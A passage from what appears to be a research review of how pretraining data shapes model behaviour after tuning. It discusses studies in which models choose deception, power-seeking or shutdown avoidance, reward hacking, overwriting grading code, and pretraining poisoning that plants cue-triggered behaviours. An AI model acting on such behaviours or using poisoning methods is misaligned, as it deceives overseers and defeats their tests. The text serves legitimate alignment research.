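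Itzhak and colleagues therefore compared the whole pattern of biases. They treated each model's scores as a list of numbers and asked whether models with the same base were more alike than models with the same instruction data. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 if each model is much closer to its own group than to the other, and near 0 if the groups overlap.

| How the models are grouped | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per scenario |
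|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By an algorithm that looks for two groups | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The base model explains the pattern in both columns better than the instruction data does. When the algorithm used the scenario scores, it split the models by base model with only two exceptions, although it was given no information about their training. The instruction data had a weaker effect, but it was statistically significant in the scenario scores.

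Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. Their data support ranking pretraining first, but grouping the models by base gives a low silhouette score of 0.1. Models with different bases were on average only 12% further apart than models with the same base, so most of the variation was among models that shared a base. Much of that variation is probably noise between seeds.

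The tuning method may also have made pretraining look more influential. To save compute, the team used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They checked that the tuned models achieved at least 85% of the original models' gain on MMLU, but the biases did not always match those of the original models. The original tuned T5 scored 0.50 on one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The team's versions, tuned on the smaller Flan set, averaged 0.10. If lighter tuning changes biases less than full tuning, more of the base model's bias pattern will remain.

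A second comparison partly answers this objection. The team tested six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B on either Tulu 2 or ShareGPT, a set of user conversations. Grouping by base model again gave a higher silhouette than grouping by instruction data (0.096 against 0.014). The groups used different training procedures, so this comparison is less controlled, but LoRA can't explain the result.

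The more serious limit for anyone studying pretraining data is that OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in size, architecture and training objective as well as corpus, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the corpus. Two models this different would be unlikely to become alike after a few hundred thousand tuning examples, so the result is not good evidence that a change to 1% of the documents would survive the same tuning. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different corpora and then tuning the copies identically, but judged it too costly. Tice and colleagues used that design, though with only one tuning recipe.

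### Asking a base model and a tuned model the same question

Comparing branches at any one stage is fair as long as every branch gets the same prompts. Retention is harder to measure fairly because it compares scores from before and after tuning, and a prompt that suits a base model may not suit an assistant.

Researchers can rarely use the chat template for both the base and tuned models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when its prompts contained the template's markers, so the researchers gave it plain text and kept the template for the tuned model. The tuned model mentioned philosophy in 34% of its replies to introspective questions, compared with fewer than 9% for the base model. The researchers acknowledge that this difference combines the effects of tuning and the template.

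Another approach is to show the base model a few solved examples first. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, does this for base models and gives tuned models only the question, because a base model without examples might fail only because it hasn't understood the required format. This is reasonable for testing knowledge but riskier for testing behaviour, since examples of an AI refusing or flattering would also suggest how to answer. Any examples used in behaviour tests should be about something neutral, such as arithmetic.

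*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used the same prompts for all 41 of its models, then retested the 21 tuned ones with questions in their own chat templates, in case the first format had put them at a disadvantage. This approach suits a retention study. The group can give the plain-text prompt to the base and tuned versions of every branch and calculate retention from those scores. It can then retest the tuned models with the chat version, which is closer to how people would use them. If the gap between branches is similar in both formats, the choice of format hardly affects the comparison.

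#### Wording and answer order

Base models are very sensitive to small changes in wording, so one prompt per question is not enough. Tice and colleagues wrote four versions of each question, with changes as small as "Response:" in place of "Answer:", and asked each version with the two options in both orders.

Reversing the options matters because some models tend to choose the first letter whatever it stands for. If a model does this on every question, averaging over both orders gives exactly 50%. A weaker tendency moves the score towards 50% and shrinks the gap between branches. Suppose two base models truly differ by 20 points but choose by letter alone on 40% of the questions. The measured gap is then 12 points. If the tuned models don't do this and truly differ by 12 points, retention will appear to be 100% when it is 60%.

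Averaging doesn't solve this problem, so the group also has to measure the preference. Tice and colleagues calculated how often each model chose the first option across both orders. For most prompts, it was between 40% and 60% of the time in every base model. A group that finds a much stronger preference at one stage should choose different wording before it calculates retention.

#### The system prompt

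A system prompt that tells the assistant to be harmless can change the gap as well as the overall level. Tice and colleagues tested their tuned models with four system prompts, from plain instructions on how to answer to "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant." Across the four, the gap between the control and the branch with documents about well-behaved AI ranged from 22 to 29 points. The base-model prompts began by telling the model it was an artificial intelligence, so the closest match after tuning is the system prompt "You are an AI assistant." The group should choose the matching prompt before seeing the results and report the others alongside it.

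#### Multiple choice or free replies

How an answer is scored can matter as much as the wording. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 95 base and tuned models on about 89,000 multiple-choice questions in two ways. In the first, the model answered the question after a prompt that ended with "the correct answer is:" for base models and with a direct question for tuned ones. In the second, the researchers turned every option into a statement and checked which one the model gave the highest probability.

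Tuned models did much better than base models of similar size at answering the question, but hardly better at ranking the statements. Bondielli and colleagues suggest that tuning mainly improves a model's ability to act on what it has learned and changes the underlying probabilities much less. Retention could therefore look high if a group measures statement probabilities and low if it measures chosen answers. The group should use one method at both stages, because a gap in statement probabilities before tuning and a gap in chosen answers after it don't form a meaningful ratio.

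Multiple choice is the easiest format to match, provided the models can handle it. Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining and reused the questions in chat format during SFT. A change in score is then less likely to reflect only a change in how well the model handles the format. This training also makes the models somewhat unusual, and choosing between two written options is very different from what an assistant normally does.

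Free replies are closer to real use but harder to compare. A base model may continue with the user's next question or start writing a different document. The group can present the prompt as a transcript and cut the reply where the next speaker begins, but the base model will still produce more unusable text than a tuned model. A sensible compromise is to calculate retention from multiple-choice scores and use free replies only to compare the tuned branches. If the two tests rank those branches differently, the free replies are better evidence about the assistant.

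#### Overlap between training data and test

If the tuning data contain some of the test prompts, every branch learns the same answers to them, and that alone can shrink the gap. Chang and colleagues removed test prompts that overlapped with the Tulu 3 data, using the eight-token check that Lambert and colleagues designed. After removing any prompts, the group should recalculate the base-model scores on the remaining ones, so that both gaps come from the same prompts.

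Overlap between the test questions and the pretraining intervention has the opposite effect and can make the original gap look too large. Tice and colleagues generated their documents from 2,671 of their test scenarios and held out another 1,503. A group that writes its own documents should also hold out some test questions and calculate retention separately for each set. If the gap survives only on the questions used to generate the documents, the model may have memorized those situations rather than changed its behaviour more generally.

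## Two sets of models trained from scratch and then tuned

Pretraining several models from scratch and then tuning them all takes a lot of compute, so few groups have done it to study behaviour. The experiment by Tice and colleagues, one of the most detailed, cost an estimated $35,000 per model. Earlier, in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted small amounts of text in the pretraining data and checked which of the resulting behaviours remained after SFT and DPO.

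### Four branches and one recipe

Tice and colleagues compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models. Each was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained on 50 billion tokens.

- The control used ordinary web text, including whatever people had written about AI.
- The filtered branch used the same text without most discussion of AI. A keyword filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, and the team replaced it with repeats of other documents.
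- The positive branch used the control's text plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well.
- The negative branch used the control's text plus the same amount about AI systems that misbehave.

The synthetic documents follow the test closely. For each of 2,671 test scenarios, language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind, in forms such as research papers, news articles and film plots. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The documents describe what the AI chose and why it rejected the alternative. The 1,503 held-out questions come from an AI safety textbook.

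All four branches then had the same SFT on 2.15 million Dolci conversations, or about 4 billion tokens, followed by the same DPO. The paper's list of datasets adds up to 259,922 preference pairs, but the accompanying text gives 150,000.

It is also unclear how much DPO contributed. The team lists a β of 5, which suits the length-normalized loss in Tulu 3, but names the algorithm only as DPO. If the team used the ordinary loss, this stage would have changed the models very little, and the results would mostly show what survives SFT.

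### How much of the gap survived

These rates measure how often each branch chose the misaligned action on the 2,671 questions with matching documents. The tuned rates cover three of the team's four system prompts, including one with only instructions on how to answer.

| Branch | Base model | Tuned, "AI assistant" | Tuned, instructions only | Tuned, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
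| Control | 44.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Positive | 9.2% | 12.4% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Negative | 50.8% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |

The gap between the control and the positive branch was 35.5 points before tuning. After tuning, it was 24.2 points under the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, so 68% of the gap remained. But the base-model prompt was neutral, while this one asks for good behaviour. Under the better-matched "AI assistant" prompt, the gap was 28.6 points, or 81% of the original.

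| System prompt after tuning | Matched questions, points | Matched questions, log-odds | Textbook questions, points | Textbook questions, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI assistant" | 81% | 77% | 87% | 76% |
| "Helpful, honest, and harmless" | 68% | 77% | 72% | 76% |
| Instructions only | 61% | 61% | 58% | 58% |

In log-odds, the "AI assistant" and "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompts give the same retention. Asking for harmlessness cut the odds of a misaligned choice by about 28% in both branches, so the smaller gap in percentage points is a floor effect. The instructions-only prompt instead lowered the control's rate of misaligned choices and slightly raised the positive branch's, possibly because it never mentions AI and so does less to make the model act like the AI systems in the documents.

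Retention was about as high on the textbook questions, so the surviving effect isn't just memory of particular scenarios. But the textbook questions have the same format and cover similar risks.

Variation between prompt wordings alone gives the 81% figure a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 95%, if the errors are independent. Variation between training runs would widen the interval, but the team trained each branch only once. If the gap between two single runs had a standard error of 7.1 points, as in the earlier worked example, a gap of 28.6 points would still be very unlikely to arise by chance. The effect of filtering is much less certain, with a gap from the control of 13.8 points before tuning and 4.1 to 9.6 points after it, depending on the prompt.

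Of the team's models, the control had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position, both before and after tuning. This would push its score towards 50% and make its gap with the positive branch look larger than it is.

### Two results in the wrong direction

The negative branch, which went from 6 points above the control to 14 points below it, already behaved oddly before tuning. Its misalignment rate fell substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of documents about misbehaving AI had not changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious fault in their setup.

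One possible explanation is that the documents gave the model a clearer idea of bad behaviour, which made it easier for later training to steer the model away from it. Tice and colleagues cite research in which some toxic pretraining text led to safer models. But two other branches, which saw documents about misbehaving AI only late in training, finished tuning 6 to 7 points above the control. Chance could also reasonably explain the result, since a 14-point difference is only about two standard errors under the same assumed noise. Repeating the negative branch with another seed would be the most direct check.

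The positive branch also got worse, though by less. Under the matched prompt, its misalignment rate rose from 9.2% to 12.4% on the matched questions and from 5.9% to 9.6% on the textbook ones. The rate rose more, from 0.9% to 14.4%, in a branch that saw the positive documents only at the very end of base training. It seems strange that a recipe with more than 100,000 safety conversations would make a model choose the misaligned action more often.

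### Whether the safety data addresses the behaviour

Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety data and the test covering different problems. The safety data is mostly about misuse, in which a person asks for something harmful and the assistant should refuse. The test is about loss of control, in which the AI itself might deceive its developers, seek power or avoid shutdown. A model can learn to refuse to help with a weapon without learning anything about how it should behave when designing its successor.

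The recipe's contents fit this explanation. CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak provide 110,295 of the SFT conversations, or 5.1%, and about 10% of the preference pairs. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak contain mainly harmful requests, attempts to get around refusals, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If none of this data is relevant to the test, tuning would not push the positive branch towards the aligned action, and the other two million conversations could weaken what that branch had learned from the documents.

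An experiment in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) supports this. The team pretrained three-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. For some of the models, about 10% of the documents contained a short first-person comment evaluating the text against a written set of values. The team then tuned all the models on 300,000 conversations and varied the share of safety prompts from 0 to 60%. These prompts came from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which are also in the Olmo 3 recipe.

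Adding safety examples about misuse made the models much harder to jailbreak, though raising their share above 5% brought only modest further gains. The larger share also had little effect on the models' choices in dilemmas where an AI could take a risky action such as deception. The comparison with Tice and colleagues' recipe isn't exact, because a language model had rewritten the replies to express the same values as the comments.

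In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the tuning data does address the behaviour. They invented a setting in which a dispatcher chooses a ship's crew, either by a charter of rules or by profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has roughly 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then ran SFT on part of the Dolci data, followed by a final round on 8,192 dispatch decisions.

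When the charter and profit favoured the same choice in all of those decisions, the model later followed the charter in 90% of cases where the two conflicted. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the decisions, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. These few examples, which bore directly on the choice, outweighed 190 million tokens of documents and lowered the rate to 13%. The model still knew the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before.

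The result was different for rules that the tuning examples never demonstrated. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the final round, whose examples otherwise all followed the charter. Training on the charter documents raised compliance with the two missing rules to 53%, from 19% in a control model. Both models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, so the documents made no visible difference to those.

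These results make Tice and colleagues' explanation plausible, but their measurements of other models show that it is incomplete. Ai2's finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model chose the misaligned action 13.6% of the time under the "AI assistant" prompt, compared with 41.0% for the control. Ai2 had used largely the same SFT and preference data, but not the added documents. A model can therefore score well after tuning on safety data that is mainly about misuse.

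There are several possible reasons. Olmo 3 also had reinforcement learning and roughly ten times as much pretraining. It is far more capable, scoring 86% on GSM8K compared with 35% for the control, so it may be better at applying lessons about harmful requests to its own conduct. Its pretraining text may also have contained more examples of well-behaved assistants.

A direct test would be to add a few thousand SFT examples in which an AI faces deception, power-seeking or shutdown and behaves well, then tune the control and the positive branch again. If the gap between them nearly disappeared, the 81% retention would mostly be due to the lack of such examples in the Olmo 3 recipe. Any group that reports high retention should check how many of its tuning examples concern the behaviour it measured, because a pretraining effect can easily survive training on something else.

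### Whether the timing of the documents matters

Tice and colleagues also added the documents late in some variants. The midtraining variants included them only in the last 9% of base training. For the continued-pretraining variants, the team trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic documents and half repeated midtraining text. Both kinds of variant used about 500 million tokens of documents, less than a tenth of the amount in the branches trained on them throughout.

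| Documents | When added | Base model | Tuned, "AI assistant" | Tuned, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Positive | Throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Positive | Midtraining | 6.0% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
| Positive | Continued pretraining | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Negative | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Negative | Midtraining | 67.2% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
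| Negative | Continued pretraining | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |

Late documents had a bigger effect on the base model, but tuning removed much of the extra effect. Under the matched prompt, retention for the positive documents was 81% when they appeared throughout, 54% when they appeared in midtraining and 61% in continued pretraining. For the late negative documents it was about 25%, perhaps because ordinary assistant training somewhat discourages misbehaviour.

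When the team posted a draft online, one reader asked whether the effect lasted because of when the documents appeared in training or because of what they contained. The reader suggested training an ordinary finished base model on the same documents just before tuning, and estimated a 50% chance that the effect would last about as well.

The continued-pretraining variant comes close to that experiment, and its results largely support the reader. After tuning, its misalignment rate was within 2 points of that of the branch that saw documents throughout, and the two rates were almost identical under the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. A group that cares only about the finished assistant could therefore get most of the benefit without repeating the pretraining. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, though, because the branch that saw documents throughout also saw about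 eleven times as many.

The reader also suspected that much of the effect came from the documents' similarity to the test. Tice and colleagues tried fiction about kind and reliable AI characters instead, and it worked much less well than the documents based on test scenarios. They accept that this similarity may be the main reason for the difference, although the fiction also contained many more words about plot and scenery.

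Minder and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of timing. One model saw the first-person comments throughout pretraining, and another saw the same comments only near the end. Both then went through identical SFT. The model that saw the comments throughout chose the risky action in AI dilemmas about 19 percentage points less often. In smaller models with less pretraining, the difference was only about 4 points. Showing the comments only near the end worked at least as well against jailbreaks as showing them throughout, so the best timing depended on the behaviour.

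The advantage of early comments on the dilemmas also depended on the tuning data, appearing only when the SFT replies expressed the same values in the same style as the comments. Tice and colleagues used standard Dolci replies, which may be partly why timing made little difference to their final scores.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also found that starting safety training earliest wasn't always best. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the models that had begun safety training about 20% of the way through pretraining were the safest under ordinary sampling. With SafeBeam, a different decoding method, starting at the beginning worked best.

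### Further training after the recipe

A company or user may continue to train an assistant for new tasks. In the larger follow-up run, Tice and colleagues trained their tuned models further on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions from midtraining and Python exercises from Dolci. The models generally kept their misalignment rates, so the gap between the branches remained.

This is good evidence that the remaining gap is stable under more training on familiar kinds of data. It is a weaker test of whether a hidden difference remains, because both types of data resemble what the models had already seen. Minder and colleagues also trained the models on less familiar material, 60,000 chemistry examples, and scores on the AI dilemmas got worse in every model. The models with early comments still did best. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples largely prevented the decline.

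Harmful training had a much larger effect. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four branches on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice. Earlier research had shown that such narrow training can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. This effect appeared in every branch, and no branch was consistently more resistant. The positive documents had lowered the model's usual rate of misaligned choices, but they did not protect it from this kind of training.

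### Limits of the comparison

The positive and negative branches that saw synthetic documents throughout also saw their data in a different order from the control, whose pretraining checkpoint the team took from an earlier project. The late variants don't have this problem because they started from the control's own checkpoint. The 27-point gap between the control and the positive continued-pretraining variant is therefore the cleanest evidence that documents added before tuning can still affect a model after it, though each of the two models had only one tuning run.

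The positive branch also lost some general ability. After tuning, it scored 74% on ARC-Easy and 55% on PIQA, compared with 85% and 66% for the control. This loss probably doesn't explain its lower misalignment rate, because another branch, trained on both filtered web text and the positive documents, scored 84% and 66% on those tests and chose the misaligned action only 10.6% of the time.

On this test, GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time as a "helpful, harmless, and honest" assistant and 99% of the time when the prompt asked what a misaligned AI would choose. This confirms that the answers are labelled sensibly, but also that a capable model can easily recognize the right one. The two-option format also leaves out long tasks with real tools.

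The 81% figure also applies only to SFT and DPO. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents with reinforcement learning and found that the documents made no consistent difference to behaviour in realistic chat and agent tests.

### Planted text in models of five sizes

Two years earlier, Zhang and colleagues had asked a similar question about harmful behaviours that an attacker might want to introduce. They pretrained OLMo-style models with about 0.6, 1, 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. For each of four behaviours, planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then tuned the models with SFT and DPO on public data for helpfulness and safety.

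Three of the four behaviours measurably persisted:

| Planted behaviour | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|
| Producing gibberish on a cue | Persisted, in up to 100% of replies |
| Repeating the prompt on a cue | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Preferring a chosen product or false fact | Persisted as a consistent bias |
| Complying with harmful requests on a cue | No consistent increase in unsafe replies |

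For the gibberish behaviour, the team also pretrained models with less planted text. The effect was about as strong when planted text made up 0.01% of the tokens as when it made up 0.1%. It was still clear at 0.001%, or one million planted tokens per 100 billion. Without the cue, the models produced no more gibberish than clean ones, so ordinary tests would have missed the behaviour.

This pattern also fits the mismatch explanation. The safety data directly taught the models to refuse harmful requests, and complying with such requests was the behaviour that tuning removed. Ordinary helpfulness and safety examples would rarely include the cues for gibberish or prompt repetition, or compare the particular products and facts in the planted text, so few examples could have corrected those behaviours.

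Zhang and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may also have failed because the models weren't capable enough to learn something so complicated. The models had only about 5% of OLMo's full pretraining, and their replies to harmful requests with the cue were often incoherent. More capable models might learn the behaviour well enough for it to survive.

Retention can't be calculated for most of these behaviours, because the team had only example replies from the base models, not rates. The results show that a behaviour remained after tuning, but not how much of it tuning removed. The team repeated the experiment at five model sizes, and the gibberish effect appeared at every size, so an unlucky pretraining run is very unlikely to explain it.

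## Tuning choices that shrink or hide a difference

Tice et al. and Zhang et al. each used one tuning recipe for all their models, so we can't tell from their results which parts of a recipe preserve an effect and which remove it. Other teams have varied the tuning. Most of them add a value or belief to an existing model by training it on generated documents, which takes much less compute than pretraining new branches. An effect added that late may be easier to remove than one learned throughout pretraining, so these studies are better for comparing tuning choices than for predicting how much of a pretraining difference will survive.

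### The amount of tuning data

A few thousand ordinary examples can eliminate a large lead. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant on about 2,500 documents that favoured animal welfare, such as policy memos and research abstracts. They trained a second copy on a similar number of questions and answers with the same message, then trained both copies on instruction data unrelated to animals. The test, ANIMA, has 26 questions, such as how to move a colony of foxes out of a city park. A language model judges whether each reply takes the animals' interests into account.

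| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

Both copies had trained on pro-animal material, so the table compares two ways of teaching the same value. It doesn't show that 5,000 examples erased that value. The gap closed in the second half of the tuning because the question-and-answer copy gained 10 points while the document copy gained about 4.

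Another of the team's comparisons is closer to a branch and its control. One model trained on 2,700 documents about animal welfare and the other on documents about urban density, then both trained on 5,000 unrelated examples. Afterward, the animal-welfare model scored 55.7% on ANIMA and the control scored 44.8%, a difference of about 11 points. The paper doesn't report this pair's ANIMA scores from before the unrelated examples, so readers can't calculate retention.

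ANIMA scores also depend on how well a model answers questions in general. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh tuned the Llama base model on 5,000 unrelated examples, with no animal documents, its score rose from 10.2% to 17.2% with one dataset and to 20.4% with another. If tuning raises a control's score like this, the gap between the control and the experimental model can narrow even though the value is as strong as before.

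The number of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the positive branch in Tice and colleagues' experiment kept most of its advantage through about two million conversations. That branch had seen 5.5 billion tokens of documents, compared with about 5 million here. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training also matters, since they added their documents to a finished assistant, while Tice and colleagues started from base models.

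With enough data, SFT can teach a skill to a model that has had no pretraining. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) compares three versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model: the released base model, pretrained on 18 trillion tokens; a version pretrained on only 10 billion tokens of general web text; and a version with random weights. Each version was then trained on about 100 billion tokens of programming problems with worked reasoning. The paper repeats the experiment with mathematics problems.

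| Pretraining | SFT | LiveCodeBench V5 (programming) | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 trillion tokens | No | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| None | Yes | 51.0% | 29.0% |
| 10 billion tokens | Yes | 53.9% | 42.2% |
| 18 trillion tokens | Yes | 60.3% | 44.8% |

On programming, the version without pretraining finished only 9 points behind the one pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. The gap was no larger before SFT, when the released base model solved just 6% of the problems and a random network would have solved none. But the result suggests that pretraining makes little difference to a skill that heavy SFT teaches. If removing all 18 trillion tokens lowers the score by only 9 points, the effect of changing 1% of them would be very hard to detect on this test.

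However, versions tuned only on mathematics did badly at programming, with or without pretraining. Hassid and colleagues also acknowledge that mathematics and programming depend less on world knowledge than most tasks do, and that they did not test reinforcement learning. Their SFT was about 25 times as long as Tice and colleagues'. The versions with little or no pretraining lagged in the first few thousand steps and caught up quickly over the first 20,000, so a group that stops earlier should expect a larger gap.

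### The subject of the tuning data

The same amount of data can have very different effects depending on its subject. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started from a Llama 3.1 model that had trained on 3,000 animal-welfare documents. Using the same settings, they trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general help, such as answering questions and summarizing, and another on 5,000 programming examples. On 30 English ANIMA questions, the score fell from 60.2% to 35.7% after the general examples and rose to 65.2% after the programming examples, though chance could explain the rise.

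Seawell and colleagues suggest that tuning interferes most with a value when the two overlap inside the model. General help involves giving advice and opinions, where concern for animals would also appear, while programming rarely involves either. They did not examine the models' internal representations, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

Some of the damage was probably not specific to animals. ANIMA includes control questions that check whether a model limits its concern to things that could plausibly suffer. The score on these fell from 56% to 22% after tuning on the general examples and rose to 78% after tuning on the programming ones. Short replies may also have contributed, because a reply loses points on ANIMA for every consideration it leaves out. When asked about wild horses on a ranch, the copy tuned on general help gave a few sentences of logistics.

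The experiment also had no control without animal documents, so it measured how far one score fell rather than whether two branches converged. A second test, of general moral reasoning, is best ignored because the paper gives the programming copy a lead of 25.5 points on 67 English questions in one place and 2.8 points in another.

This is another reason to keep each category's share the same when using only part of a recipe's data. A sample of the Tulu 3 data with a larger share of mathematics and code than the full set might preserve a value that the full recipe would weaken.

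### Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

Hu, Wright and colleagues compared training methods in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, the Anthropic study that AI Futures Project cites. Their training documents described Claude as either always or never hacking its rewards, without demonstrating the behaviour. In the Haiku model, the pro-hacking documents raised the rate of reward hacking on a set of invented tasks from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the anti-hacking documents lowered it to 2.9%.

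The team then applied each of these methods separately to copies of the Haiku models:

- Format-only reinforcement learning rewarded replies for having the right layout and for nothing else.
- Supervised tuning used example conversations.
- Helpfulness-and-harmlessness reinforcement learning rewarded helpful, harmless and honest replies, as scored by a preference model.

The tests covered the invented tasks, agreement with a user's stated politics, and a programming exercise where the model could cheat by overwriting the grading code.

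| Method | What it removed | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Format-only reinforcement learning | Little or nothing | More hacking, flattery and deception after the pro-hacking documents; less hacking and flattery after the anti-hacking ones |
| Supervised tuning | The increases in deception and test overwriting; the benefit of the anti-hacking documents on the invented tasks | A slight increase in hacking after the pro-hacking documents, possibly due to chance; some differences in flattery, but none after tuning on the production data |
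| Helpfulness-and-harmlessness reinforcement learning | The increase in test overwriting and nearly all of the increase in deception | Less hacking after the anti-hacking documents; a slight increase after the pro-hacking ones; some differences in flattery |

Format-only training is a useful baseline because it makes a base model answer in a testable form without otherwise changing its behaviour much. After this training, the model with pro-hacking documents tried to overwrite tests in only 0.09% of exercises, compared with 0.02% for the model without documents. With rates this low, it is hard to tell how thoroughly later training removed the difference.

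Hu and colleagues think supervised tuning removed more of the difference because it trains on replies from outside the model, while reinforcement learning trains on the model's own. Supervised tuning teaches both branches to imitate the same text, including its tone, judgements and omissions. Under reinforcement learning, the branches generate different replies, and training changes only what affects the reward. A branch that tends to flatter and one that tends to be frank can both stay that way if their replies get the same score.

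Measurements of model weights are consistent with this explanation. *PRISM* (2026) reports that midtraining substantially changed more than 90% of a model's parameters, while subsequent reinforcement learning changed about 5%, by amounts hundreds of times smaller. However, this compares reinforcement learning with midtraining, not with SFT, and small changes in weights can still greatly affect behaviour.

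The animal-welfare experiments give conflicting evidence on whether reinforcement learning preserves more than SFT. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that SFT greatly reduced their models' ANIMA scores, while GRPO with a reward model that scored replies for general quality did not. Seawell and colleagues found that GRPO reduced the score more. After GRPO on only 1,500 prompts, it was 15.4% with general prompts and 30.3% with programming prompts, well below the scores after SFT on 5,000 examples. For the general prompts, they used a reward model from the same OpenAssistant family as the earlier experiment. The two studies differed in their prompts and training settings, and in one version of the earlier experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh instructed the model to plan how a harmless assistant would respond. Reinforcement learning may often preserve more than SFT, but a group shouldn't assume that it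 will.

Hu and colleagues also found a difference that supervised tuning had hidden. After supervised tuning for helpfulness alone, their models all rarely reasoned about how to get a high reward. They then ran a small reinforcement learning exercise in which the grader accepted both honest solutions and technically correct hacks. Hacking increased in every model, but reasoning about reward became much more common in the model trained on the pro-hacking documents.

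These results are preliminary. The document training was unusually heavy, with 92 million tokens in one set and 150 million in the other, each repeated three times, and it made the models somewhat less capable. The team tested supervised tuning and reinforcement learning separately and expects a normal pipeline, which runs one after the other, to remove more of the effect.

### Reasoning training and the distance of the test

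OpenAI tested whether the effect of Tice and colleagues' documents survives the kind of training that produces a reasoning model. The team started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, and made three versions. They trained the first on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens), the second on the same amount about AI that misbehaves, and the third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training so that it couldn't add to or interfere with the documents' effect.

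The three versions ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, but the differences between them were smaller than in the original experiment. They were smaller still on the textbook questions, which are less like the documents. All three versions chose the aligned action much more often than the original models did, so a ceiling effect could partly explain why the differences shrank.

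The difference did not carry over to more realistic tests. The version trained on documents about well-behaved AI and the version trained on documents about misbehaving AI scored about the same on five of seven chat tests, including one on deception in real ChatGPT conversations. The first did better in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, and the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The three versions did not differ significantly on average in the agent tests, which included chances to cheat on impossible programming tasks.

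Reasoning training alone can't explain this pattern, because the same three models took all the tests after the same training. The gap was visible only on questions that resembled the documents. The documents may have taught the models something about a particular kind of story or question without ever affecting their behaviour elsewhere. In that case, reasoning training had no difference to remove on the chat and agent tests. Or the documents may have had a broader effect that the training overwrote. To distinguish these explanations, a group would have to run the chat tests after light, format-only training as well as after the full pipeline.

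On the chat tests, both versions with documents did at least as well as the version without any, and sometimes much better. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about either aligned or misaligned behaviour may make alignment more salient to a model. Documents about bad behaviour might help the model learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. Consistent with this, Tice and colleagues' negative branch ended up better behaved than its control.

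The team lists several other reasons why the result might not generalize. 340 million tokens may have been too few, the effect of documents added earlier in pretraining might last longer, and demonstrations of good behaviour might work better than fiction and news reports. The documents could also have made the models better at recognizing tests, which would improve their scores without improving their behaviour. Each version was run only once, so small differences between them mean little.

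### The data in the last stage

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of an earlier data mixture is still visible after the last stage of tuning. The mixtures differed in SFT rather than pretraining. They chose survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answer differently. They then trained 11 copies of the Llama 3.1 base model, each on a different share of Democratic answers, from 0 to 100%. The trained copies agreed with the Democratic side between 0% and 99% of the time.

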